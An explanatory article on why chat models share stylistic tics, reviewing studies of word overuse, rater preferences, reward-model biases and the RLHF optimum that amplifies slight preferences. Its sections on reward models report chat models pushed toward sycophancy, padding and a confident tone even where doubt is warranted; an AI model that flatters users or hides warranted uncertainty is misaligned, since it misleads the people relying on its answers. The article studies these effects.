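# Why chat models write the way they do: training feedback or reader preference

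## What chat-model style is and how the models are trained

A chat model is a language model that its developer has trained to answer people's requests in conversation. Examples include Anthropic's Claude, Google's Gemini and OpenAI's ChatGPT, which made chat models familiar after its release in November 2022. Readers soon noticed that these models write alike. They repeat certain words and sentence patterns, format short answers with headings and bulleted lists, and tend to give much the same answer to the same request. A common explanation is that these habits come from a late part of training, in which people or other models compare pairs of answers and the developer adjusts the model towards the kind they prefer. This is plausible, but there are other serious explanations.

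Suppose someone asks a chat model whether it is worth keeping a diary. An invented but typical answer:

> **The Power of Keeping a Diary**
>
> Keeping a diary is not just about recording events, but about understanding yourself. Let's delve into the key benefits:
>
> - **Clarity:** Writing helps you sort, process, and organize your thoughts.
> - **Growth:** Old entries show how far you've come, highlighting patterns you might have missed.
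>
> Ultimately, journaling is a nuanced, personal, and rewarding practice.

The answer is short enough to fit on a postcard, yet it has a heading and bullets with bold labels. Its first sentence denies that a diary is only a record of events, which nobody had claimed. Verbs and adjectives come in threes. The style often uses the words "delve" and "nuanced", and ends sentences with a clause that begins with "highlighting". None of these features is an error, and a person could have written any line of the answer. It is odd because it has so many of them in so little space, and because the model's next answer, about mortgages, will probably have the same ones.

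The review *Verbal tics in frontier language models* (2026) defines a tic as a recurrent expression or pattern "only weakly tied to local communicative need". Frequency is easier to count than need, so the working definition of a stylistic tic is a word, phrase, sentence pattern or format that a model uses far more often than human writers do in the same kind of text.

The two definitions do not always cover the same writing. Peng, Jing and colleagues (2026) show this in *Not X, but When*, a study of the Mandarin version of "not X, but Y". In answers from five commercial models, the formula was 2.5 to 9.2 times as dense as in comparable human writing. The team then classified 307 of the models' uses in context. Only 1.3% were defective, but 52.8% were correct but unneeded, because nothing in the conversation had raised X or the answer had already dealt with it. A third of the human writers'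 uses were also unneeded, though that figure is based on only 33 cases. A Claude model labelled the model answers, and the team then audited the labels.

### Tics and loss of variety

A model has lost variety when it gives nearly the same answer each time someone asks the same question. Researchers call this mode collapse or diversity collapse. People often confuse it with tics, since both make chat models sound the same, but a model can have either one alone.

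In a hypothetical example, human writers use "delve" in one answer out of a hundred. Model A, asked about diaries twenty times, gives twenty quite different pieces of advice, but uses "delve" in twelve of them, so it has a tic despite its variety. Model B gives the same advice in almost the same sentences all twenty times, and is just as repetitive when asked any other question. But it uses "delve" in only one of its answers to a hundred different questions, so it has no tic, and a user who asks it a single question once will see nothing strange.

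Real models do behave like model B on some requests. In *AI has a "tell" and humans can now spot it*, the newsletter writer sharmaashish describes how a team from the University of Washington, Carnegie Mellon and the Allen Institute for AI asked 25 models for a metaphor about time and collected fifty answers from each. The answers fell into two groups, variants of "time is a river" and of "time is a weaver". *Generative AI mode collapse*, a short essay on Gwern Branwen's website, suggests that this lack of variety has lasted partly because the default answer looks good and the repetition is visible only across a large collection of answers.

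The two facts are connected when the repeated answer contains a rare word. *Antislop* (2025), a study of overused patterns, found that the name "Elara" appears 85,513 times as often in fiction by Google's Gemma 3 12B as in human text. Presumably, the model keeps using the same few names when a story needs one.

### How to measure a tic

Researchers usually report a word's frequency as occurrences per million words. Dividing the model's rate by the rate in a comparison text gives an overuse ratio, and nearly all the difficulty is in choosing the comparison text.

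The cleanest comparison for a model's writing is human text on the same topic and in the same genre. For *Do LLMs write like humans?*, Reinhart, Markey and colleagues (2024) took two consecutive passages of about 500 words from each of 12,000 English texts, ranging from podcast transcripts to academic articles. They gave a model the first passage, asked for 500 more words in the same style, and compared the result with the author's real continuation. GPT-4o, a 2024 model, used "tapestry" at 155 times the human rate, and the word appeared in 23% of its outputs.

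Another choice is the base model, which has learned only to predict text and has not yet been turned into an assistant. Juzek and Ward (2025), in *Word Overuse and Alignment in Large Language Models*, had the base and assistant versions of Meta's Llama 3.2 3B continue the same medical abstracts. "Nuanced" went from 0.6 occurrences per million words to 51.4. The exact ratio is not very informative, because 0.6 per million in a text of 2.3 million words is only one or two occurrences. The hundred or so occurrences in the assistant's text are more informative. Of the 814 words that the assistant version used significantly more than the base version, it also used 813 more often than humans did.

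Comparing an assistant model with people shows whether a habit is excessive, and comparing it with its base model shows whether later training added the habit. Later training usually has several stages, and the base-model comparison cannot show which one was responsible. Juzek, Ming and Hernandez (2026) make both comparisons in *Fully Automated Identification of Lexical Alignment and Preference-Stage Shifts*, using human, base and assistant continuations of 42,000 abstracts across six model families. They switched off random sampling, so each model gave one continuation per prompt. This makes the counts repeatable, but it means the study can detect only tics and not a loss of variety. The base-model comparison also doesn't work in some languages. *Benchmark of stylistic variation in LLM-generated texts* (2025) found that most base models could not write coherent Czech.

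Raw word counts can also mislead. In Reinhart and colleagues' data, one base model used "Deborah" at 52 times the human rate, largely because a single document repeated the name 308 times. Juzek and colleagues avoid this by checking only whether a word occurs at least once in a 50-word window at the same relative position in the human and model texts.

Genre matters even more. In *Artificial Epanorthosis*, Boggia (2026) counted emphatic contrasts such as "not X, but Y" in human writing and found 1.2 per 10,000 words in encyclopedia articles and 17.2 in argumentative essays. A human essayist would therefore seem to overuse the figure fourteenfold if compared with Wikipedia. When genres were matched, three sizes of Claude used it about twice as often as people did in speeches (33.5 against 14.9) and far less often in informal questions and answers (1.3 against 8.2). The study is a small pilot,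 and neither difference would survive a strict correction for the number of genres tested, but the need to compare models with human writing in the same genre does not depend on those differences.

The human baseline is also changing. Pew Research Center's *Key words and punctuation favored by AI has spiked* tracked a list of AI-typical words in 490,000 web pages. Their combined rate rose from 11.94 per 10,000 words at the start of 2023 to 26.02 at the start of 2026. Using current web text as the human sample will therefore understate how much chat models overuse each word on the list, so careful studies use human samples from before ChatGPT.

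### The tics that researchers have counted

Researchers first studied single words. In *Why Does ChatGPT "Delve" So Much?*, Juzek and Ward (2024) identified 21 words that ChatGPT overused and that had spiked in scientific abstracts since 2020 without any obvious cause, including "delve", "intricate" and "underscore".

The contrast formula has since become the most notorious tic. *Antislop* reports that some models use "It's not X, it's Y" at 6.3 times the human rate. In *I would rather quit NLP than read another paper like this*, Zamaraeva, Gude and colleagues (2026) found that the milder form "rather than" was seven times as frequent in language technology papers in 2026 as in 2019, while "instead of", which means nearly the same thing, became rarer. They also had models write whole papers from the titles and abstracts of 2019 papers. GPT-4o used "rather than" no more than the original human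 authors, but GPT-6-sol used it about eighteen times as often and in all 200 of its papers. Tics therefore vary between generations of models, and a list from 2024 is a poor guide to the prose of 2026. Zamaraeva and colleagues also cite an industry study by the firm Graphite, which found that GPT-6 Astra used corrective phrasing of all kinds at roughly twelve times the human rate.

In *Saying More Than They Know*, Bakhshi (2026) analysed essays by GPT-5.1, DeepSeek-V3.2, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro. The models used groups of three at nearly twice the rate of human experts, who asked more than twice as many rhetorical questions.

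Some habits are grammatical, and readers seldom name them. In Reinhart and colleagues' matched texts, GPT-4o used participial clauses ("The river rose, flooding the fields") at 5.3 times the human rate and nouns made from verbs or adjectives, such as "development", at about twice the human rate. *How Human-Like Are Large Language Models?* (2026) finds both habits in newer open models in every kind of writing it tested, except the Qwen models' fiction.

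Chat models also use lists and headings heavily. Mahapatra (2026), in *From Context Shift to Stylistic Collapse*, compared how often 24 features appeared in the output of thirteen models and in a large general corpus. Numbered lists appeared at about 19 times the baseline rate, bullet points at 31 times and headings at 169 times. One small model, OLMo-1B-Instruct, inflated the headings figure by putting them in almost everything; the other twelve average about eight times the baseline. The corpus also wasn't matched to what chat models are asked to write. People mostly ask them to explain things, and explanatory writing has more headings than novels do, so part of the excess may come from the task, an effect Mahapatra calls "context shift". Em dashes, which many readers consider the surest sign of AI writing, appeared at under a fifth of the baseline rate. Pew Research Center, however, found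 that their rate on the web nearly doubled between 2023 and 2026. The findings may conflict because many of the models Mahapatra tested were small or old.

### The stages of training

Developers train a chat model in stages, each of which gives it a different signal about what to write. The stages below are in the usual order, though companies vary the order and repeat some stages.

Training begins with predicting text. The model receives a stretch of text from a huge collection and assigns a probability to every possible next token (a word or piece of a word). Training then raises the probability of the token that actually came next. The model therefore learns all the styles in the collection, and a good base model continues a sermon as a sermon and a forum quarrel as a forum quarrel. It could pick up a tic at this stage if the collection were full of it. Juzek and Ward checked this in 2024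 for the 21 words they studied, using scientific abstracts, Wikipedia and news as stand-ins for the undisclosed training data. They found the words far rarer there than in ChatGPT's abstracts.

In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the developer trains the base model to imitate example answers. The model still learns to predict one token at a time, but the examples now all show an assistant replying to a request. Style can pass directly from these examples to the model. If the people who write them use a lot of headings, the model learns to do the same. If another chat model wrote them, as is common, the new model learns that model's stylistic habits along with its knowledge.

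Next the developer collects paired judgments. One or more models produce two answers to the same request, and a rater picks the better one. Here "rater" means any person or model whose choices go into training, and "reader" means someone who reads a text for its own sake. Some public collections use human raters and others use a model such as GPT-4. The training signal is now much smaller, because each judgment records only one choice about a whole answer and gives no reason for it. If the winning answer was more accurate and also had more bullet points, the record doesn't show which of these led the rater to choose it.

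The developer uses these choices to train a reward model, which gives any answer a score. Developers usually relate scores to choices with the Bradley–Terry model, a statistical method for ranking competitors from their match results. It assumes that the chance of one answer beating another depends only on the gap between their scores. Each extra point multiplies the odds of winning by about 2.7, so an answer has a 50% chance of beating one with the same score, a 73% chance if it leads by one point, 95% if it leads by three, and about 52.5% if it leads by a tenth of a point. Training adjusts the scores to make the raters' actual choices as probable as possible. So if raters choose the answer with a certain phrase 52.5% of the time, other things being equal, the phrase adds a tenth of a point to the score. The reward model can then add that tenth to any answer containing the phrase, on any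 subject, whether or not the phrase improves the answer.

Preference training uses the judgments to change the chat model. In reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more probable and low-scoring ones less so. It credits every token in a high-scoring answer, including tokens that contributed nothing to the score. The KL penalty keeps the model near its starting point, and its strength, β, determines how much a small reward can change a habit. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses no separate reward model. For each pair, it raises the probability of the preferred answer relative to the rejected one, measuring both changes from the starting model. In effect, the change in an answer's log-probability, multiplied by β, replaces the score in the Bradley–Terry formula. Both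 methods can train style as well as substance, because the judgments don't record whether a choice was based on substance alone.

Recent models are also trained with verifiable rewards, in which a program checks whether a mathematical answer is correct or code passes its tests. The program doesn't assess the prose, but training can still change the wording because it reinforces the whole text that led to a correct result. A phrase that often appears in successful responses will become more common even if it did nothing to cause the success. This effect on style seems less direct than that of raters preferring bullet points.

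### Three meanings of "what users prefer"

Companies say they train models towards what people prefer, which can mean at least three things. It can mean a quick choice between two answers on a screen, which is what raters provide. It can mean a reader's considered judgment after reading a whole text for their own purposes. Or it can mean a reader's satisfaction after months of use, when they have seen the same phrases many times.

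Raters comparing short answers and people reading longer texts can disagree about a phrase without either group being inconsistent. A rater who sees one "not just X, but Y" may reasonably find it crisp, but annoyance can build up over a text in a way that barely affects a choice between two short answers. Two members of Zamaraeva's team labelled individual uses of "rather than" without knowing which year or paper they came from, and each found only about one in ten of the 2026 uses annoying. But 2026 papers contain eight uses on average, so by the team's estimate, about half of them contain at least one that annoys a given annotator. The two annotators expected the 2026 uses to annoy them more, which may have made them more alert to the phrase, and they seldom agreed on which uses were annoying.

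Juzek and Ward point out that the workers who rate answers are a different population from the people who use the product, and that the two groups may expect different things of good prose.

### The explanation and its rivals

According to the feedback explanation, raters have slight or mistaken preferences for certain stylistic features, a reward model learns these preferences, and optimisation amplifies them until the chat model shows those features constantly.

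Its simplest rival is that people like the style, so training has given them what they want.

A subtler view is that people like any single answer in this style and tire only of meeting it over and over.

The remaining rival puts the source in other parts of training: the original text collection, the example answers or the verifiable rewards.

Each view predicts something different. If feedback is the source, the tics should appear or increase sharply during preference training, and different feedback should produce different prose. If people like the style, readers should also choose it when they aren't rating answers for training. If repetition is the only problem, a newcomer and a heavy user should disagree about the same answer. If the cause is something else, the tics should be present before preference training begins or appear only after it ends. More than one view can be partly true.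 In their 2024 paper, Juzek and Ward listed six candidate causes for the overuse of words like "delve" and thought that several of them probably contribute.

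## How raters and reward models come to favour certain habits

The feedback explanation depends on the testable claim that raters favour answers with certain surface features, perhaps without noticing. If raters picked the answer containing "underscore" exactly half the time, other things being equal, a reward model would have no preference to learn about the word. Defenders of the explanation often add that reward models exaggerate raters' preferences. The evidence for both claims is better for length and formatting than for single words, although the words made the subject famous.

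### Do raters prefer the overused words?

Juzek and Ward ran the most direct test in their 2025 study. They had the base and assistant (Instruct) versions of Llama 3.2 3B continue 9,853 medical abstracts, then used the results to list words that preference training might have promoted. "Nuanced" was over 8,000% more frequent in Instruct's text than in the base model's, "firstly" nearly 4,800%, "reliance" and "generalizability" over 3,000%, and "underscore" about 2,800%. The list contains some junk, such as "radar", which was about 2,600% more frequent because several of the abstracts were about radar and only Instruct stayed on the subject.

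Juzek and Ward then scored each word by dividing its percentage rise by a thousand, so "nuanced" scored 8.3 points, "underscore" 2.8 and "of" almost nothing. Instruct wrote 500 versions of each of 50 abstracts from keywords. They kept the versions between 90 and 110 words long and threw out any that contained one of 21 notorious words, such as "delve", which participants might have recognised. They made 30 pairs from the remaining 8,710 versions. Both versions in a pair covered the same topic at about the same length, but one had many high-scoring words (7.2 points on average) and the other had few (1.7).

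Companies often hire raters in poorer countries where many people use English, so the study recruited its 400 participants in such countries, 90% of them in Africa and the rest in Southeast Asia. Each participant saw twenty of the pairs and chose the version they preferred overall. In the 4,039 ratings that passed the quality checks, participants chose the word-heavy version 52.4% of the time.

That preference is almost exactly what a difference of a tenth of a point in a reward model's score corresponds to. It is also roughly what the hypothesis predicts, since Juzek and Ward suppose that the preference is too slight to have been noticed. With an effect this small, the details of the study matter a good deal.

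The statistics are weaker than they look. Juzek and Ward report a highly significant result, but their test assumes that all the ratings are independent, which they aren't, because the 213 remaining participants gave about nineteen each. They also fit a model that allows for differences between participants and between pairs, but they test its estimate of 52.4% against zero when they should test it against 50%. The implied standard error is about 1.6 percentage points, so the estimate is one and a half standard errors above an even split. Chance alone would produce a gap at least that large about one time in eight.

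The study also excluded 46.8% of its participants, most for failing checks in which the text told them to click the left button, and others for rating too fast to have read much. Exclusion rates like this are common in online research, but the raters whose judgments train reward models may well include some who would fail the same checks. If hurried reading causes the lean, the study excluded the participants most likely to show it, and the figure for working raters could be higher.

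Another limit of the word list is that Instruct differs from the base model in more than preference training. Meta also gave it supervised fine-tuning, practice with tools and safety training. Juzek and Ward argue that nobody has linked any of these to overused words, but that is a fairly weak reason to rule them out. Their 2024 study had the same problem with Llama 2. ChatGPT's abstracts were more predictable than human ones for the chat version, but slightly less predictable for the base version. Something in later training therefore brought Llama 2 closer to ChatGPT's prose, but it could have been the example answers rather than preference training. The pairs may also differ in hidden ways. A version with many high-scoring words might also contain more contrast formulas, though the researchers looked through the pairs and saw no clear pattern of that kind.

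The result for "nuanced" fits the feedback explanation least well. Its use rose more than any other word's from the base model to Instruct, so raters should have especially liked it, but these participants seem to have disliked it. They chose the word-heavy version only 46.6% of the time when it contained "nuanced", against 54.5% for the other pairs. Juzek and Ward noticed this only afterwards, so it may be noise. They suggest that the word stuck out, as "delve" had begun to do. In that case, the raters whose choices shaped Llama 3.2 might not have objected to it, because they worked before the word had a reputation. This is plausible, and it would mean that an experiment with today's participants can't fully recover what earlier raters liked.

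The scoring makes this worse. One use of "nuanced" scores more points than the average word-heavy version's total, so choosing the pairs with the widest gaps tends to select pairs that contain it. The overall average implies that about a quarter of the pairs contained the word. Its score is also unreliable because the base model hardly ever used it. Repeating the experiment with steadier weights and "nuanced" on the list of banned words would be cheap and might well find a clearer preference.

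### Skimming, age and dialect

Juzek and Ward offer several possible reasons for the preference, if it is real. Their experiment doesn't show which ones apply, because it had no comparison group of older, American or unhurried participants.

Raters may favour certain words because they skim. A person comparing two abstracts on an unfamiliar subject, for low pay and under time pressure, can't easily check the content but can quickly see which one sounds more expert, and so may take those words as a sign of quality. If so, the preference comes from the rating task, and the same person might not have it when reading for pleasure.

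*Tracing How Annotators Think* (de Langis, Walker and colleagues, 2025) provides direct evidence that raters don't read everything. In the study, 300 people compared 1,000 pairs of answers, with all the text blurred except where they held the mouse pointer. They skipped about 22 words of the answer they rejected and 16 of the answer they chose, mostly towards the end. Many had apparently decided before they finished reading. A mistake in the last paragraph is therefore less likely to affect their decision than the vocabulary of the first.

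This doesn't show that raters use particular words as signs of quality. Some of the skipping was probably sensible, since people can often recognise a bad answer early on. Reading less also wasn't linked to more disagreement: participants read 58% of the words when they agreed with each other and 57% when they didn't. It may matter more that two participants made the same choice only 59% of the time, when chance would have given 50%. If so many comparisons are nearly tied, a small thing can settle them, such as an expert-sounding word or a preference for familiar wording (typicality bias).

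Raters' age might also explain the models' vocabulary. Raters tend to be young, and almost all the overused words were already becoming more common before chat models existed. Young raters may have sped up an ordinary generational change by training the models to use these words when writing for everybody. The participants in the 2025 experiment were 30 years old on average, which is consistent with this explanation, but no group of people over 60 judged the same pairs.

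The dialect explanation has had by far the most publicity. Alex Hern proposed it in the *Guardian* in April 2024, writing that "delve" is much more frequent in Nigerian business English than in England or the United States. Willison (2024), in *How cheap, outsourced labour in Africa is shaping AI English*, summarised the reasoning that AI companies outsource rating work to countries such as Nigeria, where wages are low and people's English is excellent, and that Nigerian formal writing has a slightly different vocabulary. On this explanation, the models learned "delve" from the people who trained them.

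In their 2024 study, Juzek and Ward looked for "delve" and the other overused words in the International Corpus of English, a set of matched collections from different English-speaking countries. They found no sign that the words were especially common in any one variety. However, this check could only have detected a very large difference, because most of the collections contain only about a million words. In the study's larger corpora, "delve" appeared between one and four times per million words, so a collection of that size would contain a handful of examples at most.

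Ugwuanyi (2026), in *AI systems and the reproduction of (standard) language ideologies in World Englishes*, used a much larger collection of news from the web. "Delve into" was most frequent in Asian varieties, including Malaysian, Hong Kong and Indian English, and neither Nigeria nor Ghana was near the top. Ugwuanyi concludes that the corpus evidence does not support Hern's claim. That conclusion is a little strong, because Hern's claim was about business English, and Nigeria could rank below Malaysia and still use the phrase far more than England. But the corpus gives no reason to single out Africa. Ugwuanyi also cites research in which raters from several countries described strict quality rules based on Western norms, which would tend to keep the raters' own English out of their work.

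The 201 participants in the 2024 study were all in India, and "delve into" is comparatively common in Indian English. They chose between abstracts that ChatGPT had written with and without overused words. When "delve" appeared in the first sentence, they preferred the version without it, by about 58% to 42%. In the other pairs, they slightly preferred the overused words, but the difference was too small to distinguish from chance. The study was exploratory and its materials were poor, because ChatGPT had been told to include words such as "surpasses" even where they didn't fit the research. Still, if dialect alone explained raters' preferences, people who often meet "delve" should accept it, and these participants didn't. Juzek and Ward suspect that they already associated the word with AI.

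The dialect explanation also may not show what raters prefer. Hern wrote that workers supplied "examples of input and output" in their own English. If so, the model could have learned the word through supervised fine-tuning, without any rater preferring it to an alternative.

### Length and formatting

Length is the oldest known bias in feedback, and researchers had documented it thoroughly by 2024. *Reward Bias Substitution* (2026) collects the early findings. Singhal and colleagues (2024) found that the answers raters chose tended to be longer, which lets a reward model treat length as a sign of quality. Eisenstein and colleagues (2024) found that RLHF greatly amplified a slight skew toward longer answers.

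The skew in the judgments can be very small. In the 1,000 pairs that de Langis and colleagues drew from a public Anthropic dataset, the chosen answers averaged 142 words and the rejected ones 130, but lengths varied so widely within each group that anyone reading a few pairs wouldn't notice the difference. *Preference learning in shades of gray* (2026) finds the same pattern, and finds that length alone can't effectively separate chosen answers from rejected ones. Chosen answers also had a slightly more positive tone.

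People don't always choose the longer answer. *BiasReducer* (2026) builds a test from votes on Chatbot Arena, a public site where visitors compare answers from two chat models. It keeps only votes where one answer was at least 30% longer and had at least as much formatting, but the visitor preferred the shorter one. A reward model that has learned to favour length will get these wrong. The test is useful because in most data the longer answer is often better because it contains more of what the person asked for. Counting how often long answers win therefore can't separate a preference for length from a preference for information.

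Reward models also respond to smaller features of layout. *Debiasing Reward Models via Causally Motivated Inference-Time Intervention* (2026) lists biases towards greater length, more paragraphs, more exclamation marks and more bold type. These biases are partly separate. *BA-DPO* (2026) cites work in which correcting a reward model for length did not remove its preference for certain formats.

The direction of the length bias now depends on the reward model. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each problem came with a wrong answer, a correct answer of similar length and a padded correct answer. The short correct answers averaged 171 words and the padded ones 477. A reward model that scored only correctness would prefer the correct answer to the wrong one equally often in either form. The oldest of the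 five preferred the correct answer much more often when it was padded, which is the classic length bias. Several newer ones preferred it less often when it was padded, and sometimes scored a short wrong answer above a padded correct one. Their developers had selected training data to remove the preference for length, and had apparently overcorrected.

On ordinary answers from the test set *RewardBench 2* (2025), scores still tended to rise with length. The correlation was 0.27 for one of the best newer reward models and 0.61 for the old one. Padded arithmetic is therefore a special case, and doesn't show that the newer models score long answers lower in general. Any claim that reward models give long answers higher scores now needs to specify the reward model and the kind of answer.

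One stylistic bias, against expressions of uncertainty, appeared in all five reward models. When Fein and colleagues put "I'm not entirely sure, but I think" in front of an answer, the models scored it lower, whether it was right or wrong. The models' accuracy fell by 22.6% on average when the correct answer carried the hedge. Training against such a reward model would favour a confident tone even where doubt is warranted.

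*DSPA* (2026) suggests why surface features do so well in this kind of learning. It breaks a language model's internal activity into thousands of features and looks for those associated with preferred or rejected answers. Features of tone and conversational manner were far more common among these than in a random sample, and features of subject matter were much rarer. This is partly because the method averages over many requests, and a reassuring tone can appear in thousands of answers, whereas a fact about volcanoes helps in one. But a reward model also learns from many requests, so a slight preference for a phrase can accumulate across every subject in a way that knowledge useful to one particular answer often can't. *DSPA* found few formatting features associated with either preferred or rejected answers, so its evidence supports a preference for manner more than a preference for lists.

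### Changing one feature at a time

To test whether a reward model responds to a feature itself, researchers need pairs of answers that differ mainly in that feature. In *Flattery, Fluff, and Fog*, Bharadwaj, Malaviya and colleagues (2025) made such pairs for five features: length, structure (mainly list formatting), jargon, vagueness and sycophancy (excessive agreement with the user).

The researchers took an answer by GPT-4o and had the model rewrite it with more of the feature. For jargon, an answer saying that exercise "helps maintain healthy blood pressure" might become one about "hemodynamic homeostasis". Comparing this rewrite directly with the original would be unfair, since any rewrite also changes things that nobody asked to change. So GPT-4o then rewrote the altered answer to remove the feature, and the researchers compared the two rewrites. Because GPT-4o produced both by rewriting,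 most of the accidental changes should cancel out.

The team made 100 pairs per feature and scored them with four reward models, all trained on a public collection called Skywork. For most features, people recruited online in Britain and the United States judged the same pairs, with three people judging each pair and the majority deciding. For vagueness, three of the researchers judged the pairs, because the questions were about research in their field. They presumably knew which answer was meant to be vague, so this comparison deserves less weight.

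The reward models chose the more structured answer 89.5% of the time, and people chose it about as often. But the reward models chose the padded answer in 60.1% of pairs, while people chose it in only 33.7%. For jargon, the figures were 47.5% and 20.9%. Averaged over all five features, the reward models' choices differed from the human majority's in 39.4% of pairs.

The 47.5% result for jargon is close to an even split. The reward models showed almost no preference either way, whereas people clearly disliked it. That difference is enough to cause trouble in training, because if jargon doesn't lower a response's score, the feedback won't discourage a chat model from using it.

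The sycophancy results show why the overall percentages can mislead. The reward models chose the agreeable answer about as often as people did, but their choices differed from people's on 40.6% of the individual pairs. Flattery seems to please people in some cases and annoy them in others, and the reward models had learned roughly how often people prefer it but not in which cases.

Bharadwaj's team then looked for the source of these leanings in 2,500 of the pairs used to train the reward models. When only one of the two answers had list formatting, that answer was chosen 65.5% of the time. By the Bradley–Terry formula, this equals a bonus of about 0.64 points, six times the one implied by Juzek and Ward's word experiment. When only one answer contained jargon, it was chosen 54.4% of the time. The training data therefore contained leanings that a reward model could learn. On the isolated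 pairs, the amount of a feature correlated with the reward model's choices at +0.36 on average, and with people's choices at −0.12. Bharadwaj and colleagues take this as a sign that reward models turn faint patterns in the data into strong ones.

In the structure comparison, the paper's printed instruction for removing structure is word for word the same as its instruction for sycophancy, which is to remove agreeable language. This is probably a mistake in the appendix. If the team did use that instruction, the less structured answers may have kept some of their structure, which would make the comparison harder to interpret.

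### Copying raters and misreading them

A reward model can favour bulleted or padded answers because raters prefer bullets or padding, in which case it reflects their preferences accurately. It can also favour them because raters chose those answers for some other reason, such as the extra information in a longer answer, and the model learned the wrong preference. Either way, the chat model ends up writing too many lists or too many words, so its output doesn't show which of the two happened.

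A reward model may favour a habit because its raters really preferred it, or because the model learned a preference they didn't have, and the two faults need different repairs. If the raters did prefer the habit, better modelling won't help. The company needs other raters, or has to give the same raters more time and different instructions. If they didn't, their judgments may be perfectly good, and the company has to fix what the reward model learns from them. The difference also matters for the view that people simply like this style. A real preference among raters is some evidence for that view, even if it comes only from people making quick comparisons, while a preference the raters didn't have is evidence against it.

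*Flattery, Fluff, and Fog* suggests that reward models mostly copied their preference for structure from human raters. The raters behind the training data leaned towards lists, the new human judges leaned towards them heavily, and the reward models favoured them too. The models' preference for length looks more like an error in learning what people wanted. Length was related to human choices in about the same way in the training data and among the new judges, yet the reward models favoured padding that people rejected.

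Jargon is harder to classify. The new judges disliked it, but the raters in the training data had slightly favoured it, and the reward models were nearly neutral, which is closer to those raters than to the judges. Perhaps the original raters liked expert answers that happened to contain technical terms, and the reward models learned to reward the terms themselves, which would be misreading. Or perhaps the original raters were easier to impress. The new judges had excellent work records, had passed a test for this kind of task and had to explain each choice in writing, so they may have read more carefully than raters usually do. Only the original raters could settle the question, by judging pairs of answers that differ in jargon but not in expertise.

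A reward model that disagrees with its raters hasn't necessarily misread their preferences. *SEAL* (Revel, Cargnelutti and colleagues, 2025) examined a reward model trained on Anthropic's public collection of 160,800 pairs of answers, and found that it scored the rejected answer higher in 26% of them. Although that seems high for pairs the model had already seen, human raters often disagree with one another about this kind of data, and a reward model that reproduced every choice would have learned their accidental choices along with their preferences. Revel's team also had a GPT-4 model label the pairs. It agreed with the rater in only 34% of the cases where the reward model had disagreed with the rater both before and after training on the collection, so some of those raters had probably picked the worse answer. The reward model did favour eloquence, though, scoring eloquent text 0.81 points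 higher than other text when the other labelled features, including helpfulness, were equal.

Developers usually build a reward model from an existing language model, and some of the reward model's leanings may come from that base model. *RewardBench 2* reports that reward models rank text from their own base model slightly higher than other reward models do, whichever preference data they trained on. In *Reward Models Inherit Value Biases from Pretraining* (2026), reward models built on Llama and on Google's Gemma differed systematically in the values they favoured, even after identical training. That study concerns values, not prose style, but reward models could inherit leanings in style the same way. Fein and colleagues found that all five of their reward models gave somewhat higher or lower scores to text that resembled the output of particular chat models. The correlations were weak,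 about 0.1 on average, though they reached 0.2 to 0.4 for individual models.

Juzek and Ward's experiments tested people but no reward model, so nobody can yet tell from them which fault is responsible in the case of single words.

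## How optimisation turns a slight preference into a constant habit

A reward model's preference for a phrase affects a chat model's writing only once the developer trains the chat model to get higher scores from it. The standard theory of RLHF predicts that this training will magnify even a very slight preference, by an amount that depends heavily on β, the strength of the KL penalty.

### What RLHF aims for

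In RLHF, the developer looks for the model π that makes this quantity as large as possible:

> average of r(x, y) − β · KL(π ‖ π_ref)

Here x is a request, y is an answer, and r(x, y) is the reward model's score for that answer. π_ref is the starting model, usually the product of supervised fine-tuning, and π_ref(y|x) is the probability that it gives answer y to request x. The average is over the answers that π produces. KL(π ‖ π_ref), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, measures how far π has moved from π_ref. It is the average of log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)) over π's answers, and it is zero if the two models are identical. β sets how heavily this divergence is penalised.

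At the best possible π, shifting a little probability from one answer to another can't bring any gain. So r(x, y) − β · log(π(y|x)/π_ref(y|x)), the reward minus the price, must come to the same number for every answer. Solving for π gives the optimum:

> π*(y|x) ∝ π_ref(y|x) · exp(r(x, y)/β)

The sign ∝ means "proportional to": to get actual probabilities, one divides by the total over all answers. DPO aims at the same optimum.

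GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, compare two answers to the same request, so that the total cancels:

> log-odds after training = log-odds before training + (difference in reward)/β

When β is less than 1, dividing the difference in reward by β makes it larger. Because the result is a logarithm, the odds grow exponentially with it.

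### A worked example

Participants in Juzek and Ward's word experiment chose the word-heavy abstract 52.4% of the time. The odds are 52.4 to 47.6, or about 1.10, and their natural logarithm, about 0.096, is the Bradley–Terry gap in reward. Suppose a reward model learns this gap between two phrasings of the same answer. The table shows how often the optimal model uses the favoured phrasing, depending on β and on how often the starting model used it.

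| β | The odds grow by a factor of | Share if it began at 50% | Share if it began at 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.1 | 52.4% | 1.1% |
| 0.1 | 2.6 | 72% | 2.6% |
| 0.02 | 122 | 99% | 55% |
| 0.01 | about 15,000 | 99.99% | 99.3% |

If the model starts out equally likely to give either answer, training with β at 1 reproduces the raters' split. At 0.1, the same slight preference becomes a noticeable habit, and at 0.02 a near-constant one. Developers typically choose a β between 0.01 and 0.1, according to *Diverse Preference Learning for Capabilities and Alignment* (Slocum, Parker-Sartori and Hadfield-Menell, 2025). GX-Chen's team describes 0.001 as common, and at that value a reward gap of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-reward answer by more than 10⁴³.

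This is only an illustration. The 52.4% is uncertain and comes from whole abstracts, so any single word would probably account for a smaller gap. β can also be interpreted only relative to the scale of the rewards, because doubling every reward has the same effect as halving β. Two companies that both report a β of 0.05 may therefore be applying quite different optimisation pressure.

### Why slight majorities win

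According to Slocum and colleagues, if a share p of raters prefers answer y to the alternative, the optimal model gives y a probability proportional to π_ref(y) · p^(1/β). This is the same formula with the Bradley–Terry score filled in. At a β of 0.1, training raises the ratio of raters' preferences to the tenth power. If both answers began equally likely, an 80% majority among raters becomes 99.9999% of the model's answers.

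They apply this to synonyms, arguing that when people have no strong preference between two words and split about evenly, the optimal model would still use one of them nearly all the time. That is right at the low end of their range for β but exaggerated at the high end. When β is 0.1, a 55% preference leads to 88% use, and a preference of about 60% is needed for 98% use. If the split is exactly even, optimisation doesn't change the model's starting odds of using each word.

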